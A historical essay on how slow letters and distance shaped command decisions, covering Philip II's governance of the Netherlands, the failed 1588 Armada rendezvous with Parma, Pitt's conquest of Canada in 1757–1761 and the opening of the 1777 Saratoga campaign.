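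Requesens died in March 1576. That November, mutinous Spanish troops sacked Antwerp, and the following year Philip had to withdraw them from the Netherlands. A faster courier would have told him about the mutinies sooner, but he would still have needed money to pay the men.

### Late answers bring more letters

Margaret's five letters in the summer of 1566 show how delay and overload make each other worse. She wrote the first on 4 May and the last on 19 July, sending another about every 19 days while she waited for the king's answer. Clerks had to process each letter, and each contained news that could change that answer.

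A rough calculation shows how quickly repeat letters can add to the court's workload. Suppose, using invented figures, that the court can handle 100 letters a day and receives 40 new matters daily. Suppose also that everyone waiting for an answer writes again every 19 days, as Margaret did. If answers came back at once, the court would have only 40 letters a day to handle. But couriers need 24 days for the round trip to Brussels, and in that time each matter produces an average of about 1.3 further letters. That raises the total to about 90 a day, close to the court's limit, even if the court itself causes no delay.

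The court can now keep a letter for only four or five days. If it takes longer, more than 100 letters arrive each day and the backlog starts to grow. The backlog makes people wait longer for answers, which leads them to send more letters. If the couriers needed only four days for the round trip, the court could take more than three weeks over each answer before the backlog started to grow. Distance therefore takes away most of the time that a slow decision maker needs.

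Philip avoided some of this work by answering several letters at once, as he did on 31 July. But a late answer can also create more work, because the situation has changed and the agent has to ask for new instructions. Delay also leads other people to write. Philip had left the problem waiting in Brussels, and in October 1566 his ambassador in London reported that the troubles in the Netherlands had given English Protestants a better opportunity than they had expected (translated in Hume, *Simancas*).

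### Was distance the chief enemy?

The French historian Fernand Braudel called distance "the First Enemy" in a heading of *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II* (1972). Under that heading, he begins with the time letter-writers lost waiting for replies. He saw Philip's empire as a vast transport business exhausted by its own size. According to Forum Vies Mobiles, Braudel thought that to follow Philip at his desk, we have to know which roads had regular posts, where the French civil wars held up the mail and what detours money took on its way to the bankers. Distance in this sense delayed soldiers and their pay as well as letters.

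Henry Kamen argues in his biography *Philip of Spain* that Philip was never in adequate control of events and so bears little responsibility for them. Elliott, reviewing the book, replies that the king still made the decisions, even if his ministers supplied the advice.

Parker blames the king much more, arguing in *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* that distance was a real problem but Philip made it worse. In Carr's summary, Philip could not cope with the growing volume of information, form a coherent strategy or leave his lieutenants to carry it out. Parker also thinks that overload made Philip rigid, because a man with no time to reflect tends to ignore news that does not fit his plan.

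The dates in the table support Parker on Brussels, since the longest delays came at court. Manila is a much better case for Braudel, because letters took about two years and even the most decisive king could not have run a war there from Madrid.

Macpherson objects that Elizabeth I of England and James VI of Scotland also put off decisions, though they ruled much smaller territories. This counts against blaming Philip's character alone, but it is also a problem for Braudel, because James had no distant empire to slow him down. Some of Philip's procrastination may also have been sensible. Parker himself says that Philip sometimes deliberately did nothing, and some problems may go away if a ruler waits.

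The king's meddling can also be defended. A commander in Brussels understood the Netherlands better than Philip did, but only Philip could weigh that war against the one with the Turks in the Mediterranean. As commander in the Netherlands, Alba naturally thought that the Dutch heretics should come first.

Review from the centre could also stop a governor from causing great harm. In the 1570s Philip refused to open the sluices and flood the rebel areas of the Netherlands. Macpherson notes that contemporaries thought him weak for this, but the refusal probably saved many lives, and a governor with full discretion might have ordered the flooding. But Philip's control over his governors was uneven. He disapproved of the tenth penny, a sales tax that Alba tried to impose on the Netherlands, yet Alba stayed in office until late 1573.

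Philip's defenders can also point out that the empire survived. Blond writes in *Too Much to Do* that Philip fought to keep every inch of it, through a reign with only six months of peace. Eire, reviewing Parker's later biography, lists successes including victory over France in 1559 and the conquest of Portugal in 1580. The mail may even have helped, since de Vivo, in *The composite world of early modern information*, describes information as a crucial means of joining scattered territories into one state.

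But the empire's survival is weak evidence that Philip managed it well. Most of his territories were not in revolt, and a question about a tax in Naples or a bishopric in Peru could usually wait a few months without much harm. The revolt in the Netherlands required faster decisions, and by the time he died in 1598 the northern provinces were governing themselves.

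## The Armada's failed meeting with Parma's army, 1588

In 1585 England sent troops to help the Dutch rebels and sent Sir Francis Drake to raid the Spanish Caribbean. Philip II concluded that one large attack on England would cost him less than years of defending his empire against it. In 1588 he sent about 130 ships from Lisbon to the Channel to meet Parma's army, which was waiting in Flanders, and protect it while it crossed to Kent. The fleet anchored for a day and a half about 40 kilometres from Dunkirk, one of the army's two ports, but the two forces never met.

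All dates below follow the Gregorian calendar (New Style), which Spain used. England still used the Julian calendar (Old Style), which ran ten days behind, so English accounts date the fireship attack to 28 July rather than 7 August.

### Two plans made into one

Adams (1988), in *The Armada Campaign of 1588*, traces the invasion to two proposals that Philip received in the winter of 1585–86. The Marquis of Santa Cruz, his leading admiral, wanted to land 55,000 men in England or Ireland, which would require 510 ships. The other proposal came from Alexander Farnese, Duke of Parma and governor of the Netherlands. Parma preferred to wait until he had captured Flushing, which would let a Spanish fleet use the Scheldt estuary, but he was willing to try a surprise crossing in barges and coastal boats, landing between Dover and Margate.

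By January 1587 Philip had gathered 12,000 men and 90 ships, far short of the 510 proposed. If Parma supplied most of the army, the fleet would not need to carry it from Spain, so in September 1587 Philip ordered a joint invasion. The fleet would bring 16,000 soldiers, 6,000 of them for Parma, and protect the crossing of the 30,000 to 40,000 men Parma was supposed to have waiting. By the following spring Parma had only about 18,000 fit for the invasion, and the English and Dutch were watching for him.

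The joint plan required a fleet and an army to meet at sea on a date that nobody could fix in advance. Neither of the original plans had this weakness, because Santa Cruz's fleet would have carried its own soldiers and Parma's barges would have relied on crossing unseen.

### What Philip told Medina Sidonia to do

Santa Cruz died in February 1588, and Philip gave the command to the Duke of Medina Sidonia, an experienced administrator who had tried to decline it. Hume translates the instructions that Philip signed on 1 April, along with a secret supplement of the same date. The main orders were:

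- Sail straight up the Channel to "Cape Margate", join hands with Parma and hold the passage while he crosses.
- Ignore Drake if he raids Spain, and fight only if Parma cannot otherwise cross safely.
- Keep away from the French and Flemish coasts because of their shoals.
- Land nowhere without Parma's agreement.
- If the meeting fails, consider seizing the Isle of Wight, but on no account enter it on the way up the Channel.

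Medina Sidonia had wide discretion over how to fight but hardly any over the plan itself. He and Parma could change it if they both thought it wise, but they would have to confer first. Philip suggested that the fleet contact Parma by sending boats to Gravelines, Dunkirk or Nieuport, or by landing a trusted man at night on the French coast. He did not explain how Parma's answers would reach a moving fleet.

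### Who would clear the shallows?

Parma's boats had to come out through shallow water full of sandbanks, and most were flat river barges that could neither fight nor survive rough seas. According to Adams, the Dutch had mobilised 90 ships to blockade this coast, and many Dutch vessels could work in water where a large Spanish galleon would run aground. Someone had to drive the Dutch off before the barges could leave, but Philip did not assign anyone that job in his April instructions. He told Medina Sidonia to hold the passage but also to stay away from the Flemish shoals, where the passage began.

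Parma took the blockade seriously. That summer he moved boats from Sluys to Nieuport through the canals to avoid the rebel ships at sea (Hume prints his report). In August he pretended to bring boats down from Antwerp, hoping to lure some of the Dutch away. Yet on 7 August he was still assuring the king that the enemy ships off his coast would doubtless leave when the Armada arrived. The day before, Medina Sidonia had asked Parma for 40 or 50 flyboats (small, light vessels) to help hold off the English.

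Parma had some armed ships. Valentine Dale, an English envoy in Flanders for peace talks, counted 37 in June but thought they could not stand against the queen's ships, according to his letters in Hume. The Armada had also set out with four galleys, oared warships suited to shallow water, but none reached the Channel. Its four galleasses, larger ships with both oars and sails, did get there. A correspondent in Calais thought one of them, the *San Lorenzo*, could easily have entered Dunkirk. But four galleasses could hardly have driven away a whole Dutch fleet while the English attacked from the other side.

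### A warning in June

On 10 June, off Portugal, Medina Sidonia wrote to Parma asking him to come out and meet the fleet as soon as the messenger, Captain Moresin, arrived. Moresin had reached Flanders by 22 June, when Parma wrote to the king that going out to meet the fleet "cannot be", because a few English or Dutch warships could easily destroy his boats. Parma promised to send Moresin straight back to Medina Sidonia with an explanation.

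The explanation seems never to have arrived. A storm had driven the Armada into Corunna, in northern Spain, on 19 June, so Moresin may have looked for the fleet in the wrong place. On 30 July Medina Sidonia was still waiting for Moresin's boat and feared it was lost.

Philip could have cleared up the misunderstanding. By 5 July he had seen Medina Sidonia's letter to Parma, which he mentioned in a long letter to the duke that Hume translates. He complained that it had given him the wrong idea of how much water the fleet carried, but he did not mention the request for Parma to come out. The next day his secretary sent him a bundle of letters from Flanders, noting that everything seemed satisfactory except the money. The bundle probably included Parma's warning, sent two weeks earlier. Philip replied that Parma reported some new obstacle every day. The fleet stayed in Corunna until 22 July,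 which left Philip time to correct its commander, but he already had more paperwork than he could handle. If he did send a correction, it had no effect, since Medina Sidonia still expected Parma to come out.

### The letters of July and August

The table lists Medina Sidonia's surviving letters to Parma from the final voyage, in Hume's translation. The arrival dates come from Parma's reports to the king.

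| Medina Sidonia wrote | Reached Parma | Days | What he wanted or assumed | What Parma did or answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July, at sea southwest of the Channel | 2 August | 8 | Parma should know that the fleet had sailed | Made his troops ready and replied on 3 August |
| 31 July and 1 August, off Plymouth and Portland | 5 August | 4 to 5 | Parma would join him at sea and tell him where to wait; he needed pilots | Ordered the boats inshore and the troops aboard |
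| 4 August, off the Isle of Wight | Night of 6 August | 2 | Parma should send powder and shot and prepare to put out at once | Gathered what supplies he could, but the wind kept them in harbour |
| 6 August, off Calais | 7 August | 1 | Parma should send 40 or 50 flyboats if he could not bring everything out; together they would seize a port | Told the king that his boats could not fight |
| 7 August, off Calais, carried by Jorge Manrique | Probably 9 August | 2 | The fleet had to have a port or it would be lost | Called a meeting of sailors, who judged the request impossible |

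As the fleet came closer, the time its messages took to reach Parma fell from eight days to one. But the fleet was following its messengers up the Channel, so he gained little warning. The news from Plymouth and Portland reached him one day before the fleet anchored off Calais. The letter asking him to prepare to put to sea at once arrived several hours after the fleet had anchored.

Medina Sidonia waited 13 days for an answer from Parma. On 6 August he complained that nobody had even acknowledged his letters. Parma's reply, dated 3 August, reached him on 7 August. By then the English had chased him the length of the Channel.

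The two men also disagreed about the tides. In another letter on 7 August, Medina Sidonia urged Parma to leave before the spring tides ended, because he thought the water at Dunkirk would then be too low. Parma wrote on the letter that very few of his boats needed a spring tide and that he had never thought of waiting for one.

### A day and a half at Calais

Medina Sidonia had meant to stop much earlier. On 30 July, in sight of the Lizard in Cornwall, he told the king that he would go no further than the Isle of Wight until he heard from Parma, since Flanders had no harbour for his ships (Hume). As he understood the plan, Parma would come out as soon as the fleet arrived. On 31 July the English fleet under Lord Howard got upwind of him and began to follow, firing at his rear but staying too far away for the Spaniards to board. By 4 August, when he wrote to Parma from off the Isle of Wight,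 he was running short of ammunition and expected to reach the Flemish coast soon.

Medina Sidonia anchored off Calais on the afternoon of 6 August, though nobody had planned a halt there. His officers disagreed about stopping, but he feared that the current would carry the fleet into the North Sea and that it would struggle to get back. Adams thinks that by "Cape Margate" Philip meant the coast beside the Downs, a large anchorage off Kent where the fleet could have managed without a port. The English also expected Medina Sidonia to go to the Downs. While he was off Calais, some 40 more English ships under Lord Henry Seymour joined Howard there.

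Towards midnight on 7 August, the English sent seven or eight burning ships towards the Spanish anchorage with the wind and tide behind them. Medina Sidonia had foreseen this and told his captains to slip their cables and return later for their anchors, but the tide carried them too far to get back. Jorge Manrique, the fleet's inspector general, reported that they had left nearly 300 anchors behind. On 8 August the English attacked the scattered ships off Gravelines. One Spanish ship sank and three ran aground. The next day a gale nearly drove the rest onto the sandbanks of Zeeland, then changed direction and blew them into the North Sea.

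In *Letter from Sir Francis Drake to Sir Francis Walsingham, 29 July 1588*, written after the battle, Drake told the queen's secretary that the English had forced the enemy so far downwind that he hoped Parma and Medina Sidonia "shall not shake hands this few days".

The fleet had waited about 32 hours, but by Parma's own account his army needed about four days to embark. He wrote that he ordered the embarkation on 5 August and found it almost complete at Nieuport on the evening of the 8th, after 16,000 men had boarded there that day. At Dunkirk, his next stop, men were still on the quay. Adams dates the order to 8 August, which would mean a much faster embarkation, and an anonymous Spanish narrative in Hume dates the boarding to 9 and 10 August. Whichever dates are correct, the fleet had left before all of Parma's men were aboard.

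If Parma had begun loading on 2 August, when he first heard that the fleet was coming, his men could have been ready by the 6th. He had reason to wait, because the boats were so cramped that he expected troops to fall ill and die if they stayed aboard for long.

### What would instant messages have changed?

If the two dukes could have talked at any time after the fleet left Corunna, Medina Sidonia could have told Parma when he expected to reach Calais, and Parma could have loaded his boats in time. Parma could also have explained that most of his boats were river barges, so Medina Sidonia would not have spent the voyage expecting another war fleet to join him.

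With faster messages, Parma and Medina Sidonia would have learned sooner that they were stuck, but they could not have solved the problem. Parma would have said that he would leave harbour as soon as the sea was clear. Medina Sidonia would have answered that his large ships could not enter the shallows to clear it, and that he was short of ammunition against an English fleet that had lost almost nothing. Neither man had enough small warships to drive off the Dutch. On 8 August Parma wrote that the wind would have kept his boats in port even without an enemy outside.

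Separate forces could meet without fast messages if each could reach the meeting place on its own, as three British armies did at Montreal in 1760. Parma's army could not do this because it could not get out of port.

Slow messages may have done more harm by stopping the fleet from taking a harbour. Medina Sidonia had worried about shelter since June, and on 10 August Parma wrote that he had always supposed the fleet would secure a port on its way up the Channel. Even Philip had changed his mind by then. On 1 August he advised Medina Sidonia to take an English port, and on the 7th he repeated the advice and recommended the Thames (Hume). But the orders of 1 April, now out of date on this point, still barred the duke from the Isle of Wight on the way up and from landing anywhere without Parma's consent.

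If Medina Sidonia had been able to consult Parma from off the Isle of Wight on 4 August, the two could have agreed to change the plan, as they had the power to do. The English might well have beaten off a landing on the island, but if it had succeeded, the Armada would have had a sheltered anchorage instead of lying in the open off Calais. Even then, Parma's army would have been in Flanders behind the Dutch blockade. When Medina Sidonia later asked Parma to help capture the island, Parma's sailors told him that the barges could not possibly make the voyage of seven or eight days.

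### Was Parma ready?

Spaniards were complaining about the boats within days. Juan Manrique, who had come to embark in Flanders, wrote on 11 August that he had found them unfinished, without guns or food. He blamed the seamen and officials, who he thought wanted to prolong the war, and said that hardly anyone worked as hard as Parma. The writer of a harsher letter from Calais, also translated by Hume, claimed that the vessels needed another fortnight because officials had been busy stealing, and that this neglect had cost Parma his reputation. He also reported gossip from English envoys, who wondered whether Parma had held back out of jealousy of Medina Sidonia.

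Parma replied that the boats had been fit for months to carry men across, which was all he needed them to do. The missing guns therefore prove little. Unfinished hulls and missing food are more serious, although Parma had warned the king on 20 July that he would soon be unable to buy his troops' daily food. His figure of 16,000 men aboard in one day is hard to reconcile with boats that needed two more weeks. He had a reputation to protect, but the anonymous narrative also places most of the army aboard at Nieuport by 9 August.

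Historians have come to judge Parma less harshly. Adams says that research by Geoffrey Parker and others has raised the possibility that Parma's force was better prepared than once thought. Parker and the archaeologist Colin Martin argue in *The Spanish Armada* (1988) that his army was ready to cross and that the plan failed where the army and fleet had to join. Parker has also argued that Parma's veterans, once ashore, would have had a good chance against England's poorly trained militia.

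There is fairly good evidence that Parma's soldiers were ready to board their barges, but they could be ready and still be unable to get past the Dutch. For the plan to work, Medina Sidonia had to defeat the English fleet or keep it away, then hold an anchorage near Kent while someone opened the way out of Dunkirk and Nieuport. Adams counts about 50 effective fighting ships on each side, but the English had better guns and faster ships. Medina Sidonia wrote on 4 August that he had tried his hardest to bring the English to close quarters and failed.

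In 1586 Parma had wanted to capture Flushing first, which would have given the fleet a refuge close to the army. This would have removed one of the plan's worst problems, but Philip was unwilling to wait. Philip did prepare for a partial failure by giving Medina Sidonia a sealed letter for Parma with terms for a compromise peace. The first demand was freedom of worship for English Catholics.

### Was Madrid too far away?

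Philip's August letters to the fleet probably did little damage, because the campaign was over before anyone could have acted on them. He recommended the Thames on 7 August, hours before the fireships attacked. On 18 August, misled by a report of victory that had come through France, he told Medina Sidonia to pursue the English and join Parma. By then the Armada was on its way home around Scotland.

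The mail was fast enough for Philip to make the main decision, which was whether the Armada should continue. The fleet spent 33 days in Corunna after the June storm. On 24 June Medina Sidonia advised him to seek honourable terms with England, because the ships were damaged, the food was bad and the combined Spanish forces were too weak. Philip rejected this advice, and by 6 July the duke had the king's letters of 26 June and 1 July, ordering him to carry on. A round trip of about 12 days during a 33-day stay gives a delay ratio of roughly 0.4.

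Medina Sidonia and Parma both answered to Philip, but neither could order the other to solve the problem of the shallows. Only Philip could settle the matter, and he was nearly two weeks away by courier, so the two dukes had to coordinate with each other. Medina Sidonia's letter of 6 August took a day to reach Parma in Bruges, about 100 kilometres from Calais, and an answer would have taken at least another day. Dividing this two-day round trip by the 32 hours that the fleet could wait gives a delay ratio of 1.5.

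Parma could have shortened the round trip by moving to Dunkirk as soon as he knew the fleet was in the Channel. On 7 August he explained to the king that he had stayed in Bruges to finish his business and write his dispatches.

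## Pitt's direction of the Seven Years' War, 1757–1761

Britain conquered French Canada between 1758 and 1760, although letters from London took far longer to reach its generals than Philip II's letters had taken to reach the Armada. William Pitt wrote the government's orders to America as secretary of state. He took office in December 1756, lost the post in April 1757, regained it in June and resigned in October 1761.

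France defended Canada at a few strong points. The fortress of Louisbourg, on Cape Breton Island, guarded the approach to the St Lawrence River, on which Quebec and Montreal stood. Forts at Ticonderoga and Crown Point blocked Lake Champlain, the shortest way from New York to Montreal. A longer route ran west to Lake Ontario and then down the St Lawrence through dangerous rapids.

### Too late for Louisbourg

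Pitt's first campaign failed. He asked the colonies for troops in February 1757, and Britain planned to attack Louisbourg that summer. Kimball (1906), in *Correspondence of William Pitt*, lists letters reporting that the soldiers sent from Britain finished boarding their ships only on 7 May. By the time they joined Lord Loudoun, the commander in chief in America, at Halifax, a strong French fleet was in Louisbourg harbour, and Loudoun gave up the attack. While he was away, the French captured Fort William Henry on the New York frontier, and in September a storm disabled the British fleet.

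Faster mail would have helped little, since the expedition started late and met a fleet it could not safely challenge. Pitt started earlier for 1758, writing to his generals and governors on 30 December 1757. Admiral Boscawen's ships sailed on 19 February. He reached Louisbourg with 23 ships of the line, the largest class of warship, and found only five French ones in the harbour, according to a history reprinted by Dinsmore Documentation. General Jeffery Amherst landed with about 12,000 men and took the fortress in seven weeks.

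Pitt kept to this timetable in later years. Armies in the north could do little before the ice melted, so an order could spend two months at sea in winter without going out of date. If a plan has to last a year, a four-month round trip gives a delay ratio of about 0.3.

### A general Pitt could not replace in time

On 8 July 1758 General James Abercromby sent his infantry straight at the French defences outside Ticonderoga. He lost almost 2,000 of his 15,000 men in six hours, as American Heritage's *oh Amherst, Brave Amherst…* (2025) recounts. Slow mail kept Abercromby in command after the defeat, though it had nothing to do with his decision to attack. Pitt recalled him on 18 September, but Amherst did not learn that he was to take over until 9 November, four months after the battle, when the season for fighting had ended.

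Amherst had hoped to go on from Louisbourg to Quebec that year. When he heard about Ticonderoga, he took troops to help Abercromby instead.

Abercromby also used his discretion successfully when he let Colonel John Bradstreet attack the French fort at Cadaraqui on Lake Ontario, a raid Bradstreet had planned himself. Bradstreet captured the fort. Pitt read the news on 30 October and sent the king's thanks. If Bradstreet had needed London's permission, he would have had to wait until the following year.

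### The orders for 1759

Pitt had to plan the next campaign without knowing how the last one had ended. On 9 December 1758, his latest dispatches from America were three months old. Abercromby had held back a mail ship at New York because a French privateer was cruising off the coast. Mail was also delayed there on other occasions, and British History Online's *Journal, January 1760* (1935) records a Post Office complaint that packets had been "unreasonably detained" at New York.

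Pitt dealt with his ignorance by sending the orders in two parts. On 9 December he told the governors to raise men and Amherst to repair weapons and build boats, preparations that any plan would require. He sent the plan itself on 29 December.

| Operation | What Pitt fixed | What Amherst could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, from the sea | James Wolfe to command 12,005 regular soldiers; assemble at Cape Breton around 20 April; sail around 7 May | Where the troops boarded; whether to swap a regiment in an emergency, if the total stayed the same |
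| Canada, from the south | An invasion early in the year, under Amherst himself | Which route to use; whether to attack Montreal, Quebec or both; whether to divide the army |
| Lake Ontario | Rebuild the fort at Oswego during the year | Whether he could also attack Niagara |
| Southern colonies | John Forbes to command, if he was well enough | Forbes's replacement, if necessary, and which attacks to make |

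Pitt's letter shows that London made the main choices, although Amherst decided much of how to carry them out. American Heritage instead credits Amherst with planning all of this and giving Wolfe the Quebec command.

Pitt was strictest about the attack on Quebec because the army and navy had to meet. He could not let each commander choose a date and then wait while they agreed on one by letter. He left the route of the land invasion to Amherst, who would know about "emergent Circumstances, not to be known here".

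Pitt also planned for things to go wrong. He was sending ships with a total capacity of 20,000 tons from Britain, but told Amherst to hire at least another 6,000 tons in America in case the British ships arrived late or damaged. If some of the troops were not ready, the rest were to go without them. He enclosed copies of his letters to the governors, so Amherst knew what the colonies had been told to do.

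Pitt's letter of 9 December reached Amherst on 15 February, 68 days later. The next day, Amherst told the southern governors to have their men ready by 10 April, "notwithstanding Mr. Pitt's Letter", in a circular printed by MosaicNC, a collection of North Carolina documents. Pitt had asked for them by 1 May. The duplicate of Pitt's circular of 29 December left by packet on 13 January. If it also took 68 days, it would have arrived around 22 March, about four weeks before the troops had to assemble at Cape Breton.

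Forbes had captured Fort Duquesne, at the site of modern Pittsburgh, on 25 November, but Amherst could not send the news from New York until 18 December, so Pitt could not have known of it when he wrote on the 29th. He had left his plans for the southern attacks so open, however, that the news made none of his orders wrong. On 23 January he added an order to restore the fort and asked Amherst to consider an advance to Lake Erie.

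Pitt ordered Admiral Durell, who was wintering at Halifax, to enter the St Lawrence as soon as the ice allowed and stop French ships from reaching Quebec. Durell left too late, and a supply convoy got there ahead of him. Wolfe also had only about 8,500 soldiers instead of the promised 12,005. But a larger British fleet followed Durell, carried Wolfe's army to Quebec and kept it supplied there all summer.

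### Paying the colonies

Pitt also depended on colonial assemblies, which voted the men and money and had their own aims. In Maryland and Pennsylvania, quarrels between the assembly and the governor had delayed both the men and the money. Pitt could not settle such disputes by letter, so he offered to share the cost.

According to a letter to Rhode Island described by AM Digital, the king would provide arms and supplies for the 1759 campaign, while the colonies recruited, clothed and paid their men. Pitt had promised in December 1757 to ask Parliament to repay the colonies. A year later he told them to send agents to London with documents proving their expenses. An assembly could therefore spend money first and argue about repayment later, without waiting months for London to approve each bill.

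The offer was less useful to a poor colony. Governor Arthur Dobbs reported that North Carolina had raised more than £66,000 for the war but had neither money nor credit to pay its soldiers outside the province. Forbes had to lend him their pay against North Carolina's share of a £50,000 grant from Parliament. Maryland was harder to persuade. In a draft of February 1760, also printed by MosaicNC, Amherst complained that Maryland had failed in its duty in the last two campaigns.

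Even colonies that cooperated were slow to send men. Pitt wanted the 1759 campaign to begin by 1 May, but Amherst did not set off up Lake George until 22 July, 82 days late. This delay was longer than most letters from London took to cross the Atlantic.

### Amherst stops at Crown Point

The French had orders to abandon Ticonderoga and Crown Point when the British approached, and Amherst occupied both with few losses. He then stayed at Crown Point until October. Wolfe was already outside Quebec, about 400 kilometres away, and Amherst never reached him.

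Amherst's soldiers travelled in open boats, and four small French warships controlled Lake Champlain. The same problem had trapped Parma in 1588. Unlike Parma, Amherst had time to build his own squadron, but it was not ready until 11 October. His ships drove three of the French vessels into a bay, where the French crews sank them or ran them aground. In *Amherst to Sharpe*, a letter to the governor of Maryland, he wrote that contrary winds and the late season had then forced him to turn back.

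News from the other armies reached Amherst slowly. He learned in mid-August that Niagara had fallen in late July, and on 18 October that Wolfe had died winning Quebec a month before. If he had known in August that Wolfe was making little progress, he might have built his ships faster or taken more risks. Nineteenth-century critics such as Francis Parkman thought him too cautious in any case. He spent part of those weeks rebuilding Crown Point on a grand scale and cutting a road across Vermont, projects that would have been hard to justify if he had been hurrying to help Wolfe.

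Wolfe won without Amherst partly because Pitt's plan did not require the two armies to meet. Amherst also helped from a distance, because the French had to keep troops at Isle-aux-Noix, an island fort north of Lake Champlain, to face him. They had withdrawn about 2,900 men there from Ticonderoga. Pitt had predicted that an early advance on Canada's other frontiers would make the French divide their forces.

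### Three routes to Montreal

In January 1760 Pitt ordered Amherst to conquer the rest of Canada. This time the letter took 44 days to reach him. By April Amherst had decided to send three armies against Montreal, and he chose to lead the largest along the roundabout western route, which would cut off a French retreat towards the Great Lakes.

| Commander | Soldiers | Departure | Route | Arrival at Montreal |
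|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Murray | About 2,500, later 3,500 | Quebec, 14 July | Up the St Lawrence by ship | 7 September |
| Jeffery Amherst | About 11,000 | Oswego, 10 August | Down the St Lawrence from Lake Ontario | 6 September |
| William Haviland | About 3,500, a common estimate | Crown Point, 11 August | Lake Champlain and the Richelieu River | 8 September |

Murray, who governed Quebec after its capture, set out before his reinforcements from Louisbourg had arrived because he assumed Amherst must be on the move. He also requisitioned ships without waiting for Amherst's permission. *The Life of General The Hon. James Murray* traces his voyage past the French batteries. He reached Sorel, about 70 kilometres below Montreal, on 13 August.

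Haviland besieged Isle-aux-Noix until the French abandoned it on 28 August. Amherst had to get past Fort Lévis, on an island in the upper St Lawrence. He surrounded it on 18 August, opened fire on the 23rd and took it on the 25th, according to his dispatches in The London Gazette. On 4 September, 84 of his men drowned in the rapids. He landed on Montreal island two days later, and the governor of Canada, the Marquis de Vaudreuil, surrendered the whole colony on 8 September.

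Pitt had no part in these last decisions. His letter of 20 June reached Amherst on 30 August, 71 days later. On 5 October, while the captain carrying Amherst's report on Fort Lévis was still on his way to London, other officers arrived there with a copy of it and the news that Canada had surrendered.

The three armies arrived within 48 hours of each other, but the plan was less exact than this suggests. Murray was in contact with both of the other commanders during the advance, although Parkman wrote that the armies had no possibility of communicating. When Murray reached Sorel, he sent a message to Haviland, and on 3 September he heard that Haviland expected to be opposite Montreal in two or three days. He also forwarded to Amherst an offer of surrender from Vaudreuil that he had refused to accept himself.

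The three armies arrived together mainly because Murray could wait. He spent more than three weeks on the last stretch of river, safe aboard his ships, whereas the Armada had waited only 32 hours off Calais. Amherst also had authority over the other two commanders, so he could settle disagreements without referring them to London. Another British plan to bring separate armies together, in 1777, failed badly.

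### Why the French could not beat them one at a time

The Chevalier de Lévis, who commanded the French troops, saw the weakness of Amherst's plan. He meant to gather his forces near Montreal and attack whichever British army arrived first. Murray's army arrived first, and in mid-August it was probably also the weakest.

Lévis could not make Murray fight, because Murray kept most of his men aboard ship and landed only detachments that could re-embark before the French reached them. If Lévis marched against Haviland, Murray could sail to Montreal, whose walls were too weak to stop a sudden assault. On 7 August Lévis wrote that Murray's advance would force the French to abandon all their frontiers and let the three British armies join unopposed.

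Lévis was losing his army. In the spring he had besieged Murray in Quebec and nearly taken the city before British ships arrived and drove him off. The siege left him with hardly any artillery or powder. The Canadian militia lived on farms along the river, where Murray could burn their homes or stop them bringing in the harvest. Murray disarmed one parish after another, and at Sorel he burned most of the houses because the men had taken up arms. Many of the other militiamen went home. Murray had calculated in July that, without the militia, the French army would not be much larger than his own once reinforcements had brought his to 3,500 men.

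Lévis could do more to hinder Amherst, since a small force at the rapids might have caused heavy losses. The French sent a party there but barely opposed him. By that time their Indigenous allies had made peace with the British, and soldiers were deserting.

### How much credit did Pitt deserve?

The historian Basil Williams attributed Britain's victories to Pitt's "wise choice of commanders on land and sea". Julian Corbett, a historian of British strategy in the war, thought that no great war minister had appointed so many bad commanders. *William Pitt and the Generals* (1971) cites three raids on the French coast in 1757 and 1758 in support of Corbett's view.

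These raids are a good test of whether distance was Pitt's main difficulty, because the commanders were only a few days away by ship. He tried to control them closely, and in June 1758 he exchanged several letters with them within a week. But the first force left Rochefort without attacking the town, and the last lost heavily when the French caught it re-embarking at Saint-Cast. The raiders landed in France, however, where the enemy could bring up troops by road, so their failures don't prove that Pitt would have done better to leave the commanders alone.

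Pitt's record in choosing commanders for America was mixed, and he did not always have a free choice. He had to accept Abercromby for political reasons. He tried to make up for this by appointing the much abler Lord Howe as second in command, but Howe died in a skirmish two days before the attack on Ticonderoga. Pitt had scarcely heard of Amherst until General John Ligonier, the army's commander in chief, recommended him, and Pitt's contribution was to overcome the king's objections.

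Pitt's opinion of an officer did not always determine how that officer was treated. Thomas Gage had stalled at Oswego in 1759, and in February 1760 General Amherst's brother William wrote from London that Pitt was "very angry with Gage". The general took over the western army himself but kept Gage with him, and praised his help after Montreal surrendered.

Richard Middleton, in *The Bells of Victory* (1985), divided the credit among Pitt's colleagues and the government departments. The Duke of Newcastle raised the money, Lord Anson ran the navy, Ligonier advised on the army, and officials organised the ships and food. Pitt's published letters make it easy to overlook them. He signed the order for 20,000 tons of shipping, but others had to find the ships. His signature shows that he approved a plan, but it is much weaker evidence that he devised it.

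Middleton's argument fits Amherst's appointment well. Even on Middleton's account, Pitt played an important part, since he kept Canada as the objective for three years and persuaded the colonies to help. His habit of giving Amherst several ways to reach the same goal also helped keep the plans workable when news arrived late.

Numbers mattered at least as much. Amherst had about 18,000 men for the final campaign, several times as many as Lévis could keep together. This advantage let him start from Oswego more than three months after Pitt's target date of 1 May and still win before winter. Abercromby lost at Ticonderoga in 1758 despite having about four times as many men as the French, but Britain could replace its losses and try again the next year.

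Britain's advantage over France in Canada was its navy's control of the Atlantic. Slow letters cannot explain why Britain won, because French ministers ran Canada across the same ocean and waited just as long for news. But British warships could also stop the men and powder that France sent in reply. Lévis had asked for a ship with guns and ammunition to reach him at Quebec in April 1760, before the British fleet. If one had arrived in time, Murray might have lost the city weeks before Pitt knew it was under siege.

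## The British campaigns of 1777 and the surrender at Saratoga

Three British armies had joined up at Montreal in 1760, but Britain's forces failed to do the same in 1777. That summer General John Burgoyne marched south from Canada towards Albany, on the upper Hudson River. Sir William Howe, the commander in chief, took the largest British force by sea to capture Philadelphia and left Sir Henry Clinton with a garrison in New York. Neither man reached Burgoyne, who surrendered his army at Saratoga on 17 October, about 50 kilometres short of Albany. Within months France had entered the war on the American side.

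Willcox (1962), in *Too Many Cooks*, judges the planning for this campaign the worst the British did in the war. Their three armies were too far apart to help one another, so the Americans could concentrate their forces against any one of them. Slow mail contributed to the poor planning, but the men responsible for the planning also had several chances to talk in person.

### What each man expected

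Lord George Germain, the secretary of state for the American colonies, hoped to win the war in 1777 without sending many more troops. According to Luzader's *Saratoga*, he doubted that the British would keep supporting the war if it became too expensive.

In November 1776 Howe's army was chasing George Washington across New Jersey, and Howe thought 35,000 men might let him end the war in a year. He would send 10,000 up the Hudson to meet an army from Canada, and another 10,000 from Rhode Island towards Boston. He did not expect the Canadian army to reach Albany before September.

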